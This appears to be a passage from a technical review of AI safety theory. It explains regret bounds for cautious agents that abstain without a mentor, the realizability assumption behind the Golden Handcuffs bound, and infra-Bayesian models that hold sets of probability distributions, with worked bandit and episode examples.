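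In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut says that perhaps the most important limitation of the work on asking for help is that a mentor may be unavailable, and describes a result by Liaw and Plaut (2026) that doesn't require one. At each step, their agent either follows a policy it learned in training or abstains and receives a reward of 0. At first it acts only in states close to those it knows from training, and it can explore further if it has a longer lifetime. Its regret relative to the optimal policy is sublinear if reward changes gradually from state to state.

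But the theorem also assumes that states are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the agent's actions do not affect what it faces next. One bad action can lose a lot of reward, but it cannot trap the agent. Providing the fallback also requires some of the knowledge that a mentor would otherwise supply, since somebody has to know that abstaining is safe.

### When no model is exactly right

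The Golden Handcuffs bound also requires the true environment to be in the agent's class. This is a mild assumption for a universal mixture, but then no program can compute the agent's policy. Cohen and Hutter restrict the class to environments that a program can simulate within given limits on time and memory. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the resulting algorithm is still very slow, and hope that neural networks can approximate it.

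A practical agent therefore has to use a smaller class, which probably leaves out the true environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* argues that no tractable class could contain an exact description of the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent. It instead uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a model can describe some aspects of the environment and leave others unspecified.

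Such a model gives each action a set of probability distributions instead of one. The environment may follow a different distribution from the set at each step, even to the agent's disadvantage. In a bandit, for example, a model might assign the left arm a 0.6 probability of giving a reward of 1 and the right arm a probability of at least 0.7. The right arm's true probability can then vary between 0.7 and 1 in any pattern without making the model wrong.

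The regret is how far the agent's reward falls below the best reward that a correct model guarantees. In the bandit this is 0.7 per step, or 700 over 1,000 steps. As with mentors, the result depends on the standard of comparison. Against the best policy in hindsight, the regret in some environments of this kind is exponential in episode length.

For environments that restart after every *H* steps, with *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes, the regret bound is of order

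$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

ignoring logarithms. With *H* = 10, *S* = 10, *A* = 2 and a million episodes, this is about 450,000, compared with 2.7 million for the best earlier bound. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower regret bounds for bandits with set-valued models.

These results weaken the assumption about the true environment but don't remove it, because at least one model's constraints must still hold. A very vague model's constraints are easy to satisfy but guarantee little reward. The algorithm behind the bound for restarting environments is also computationally inefficient, and the restarts rule out lasting traps.
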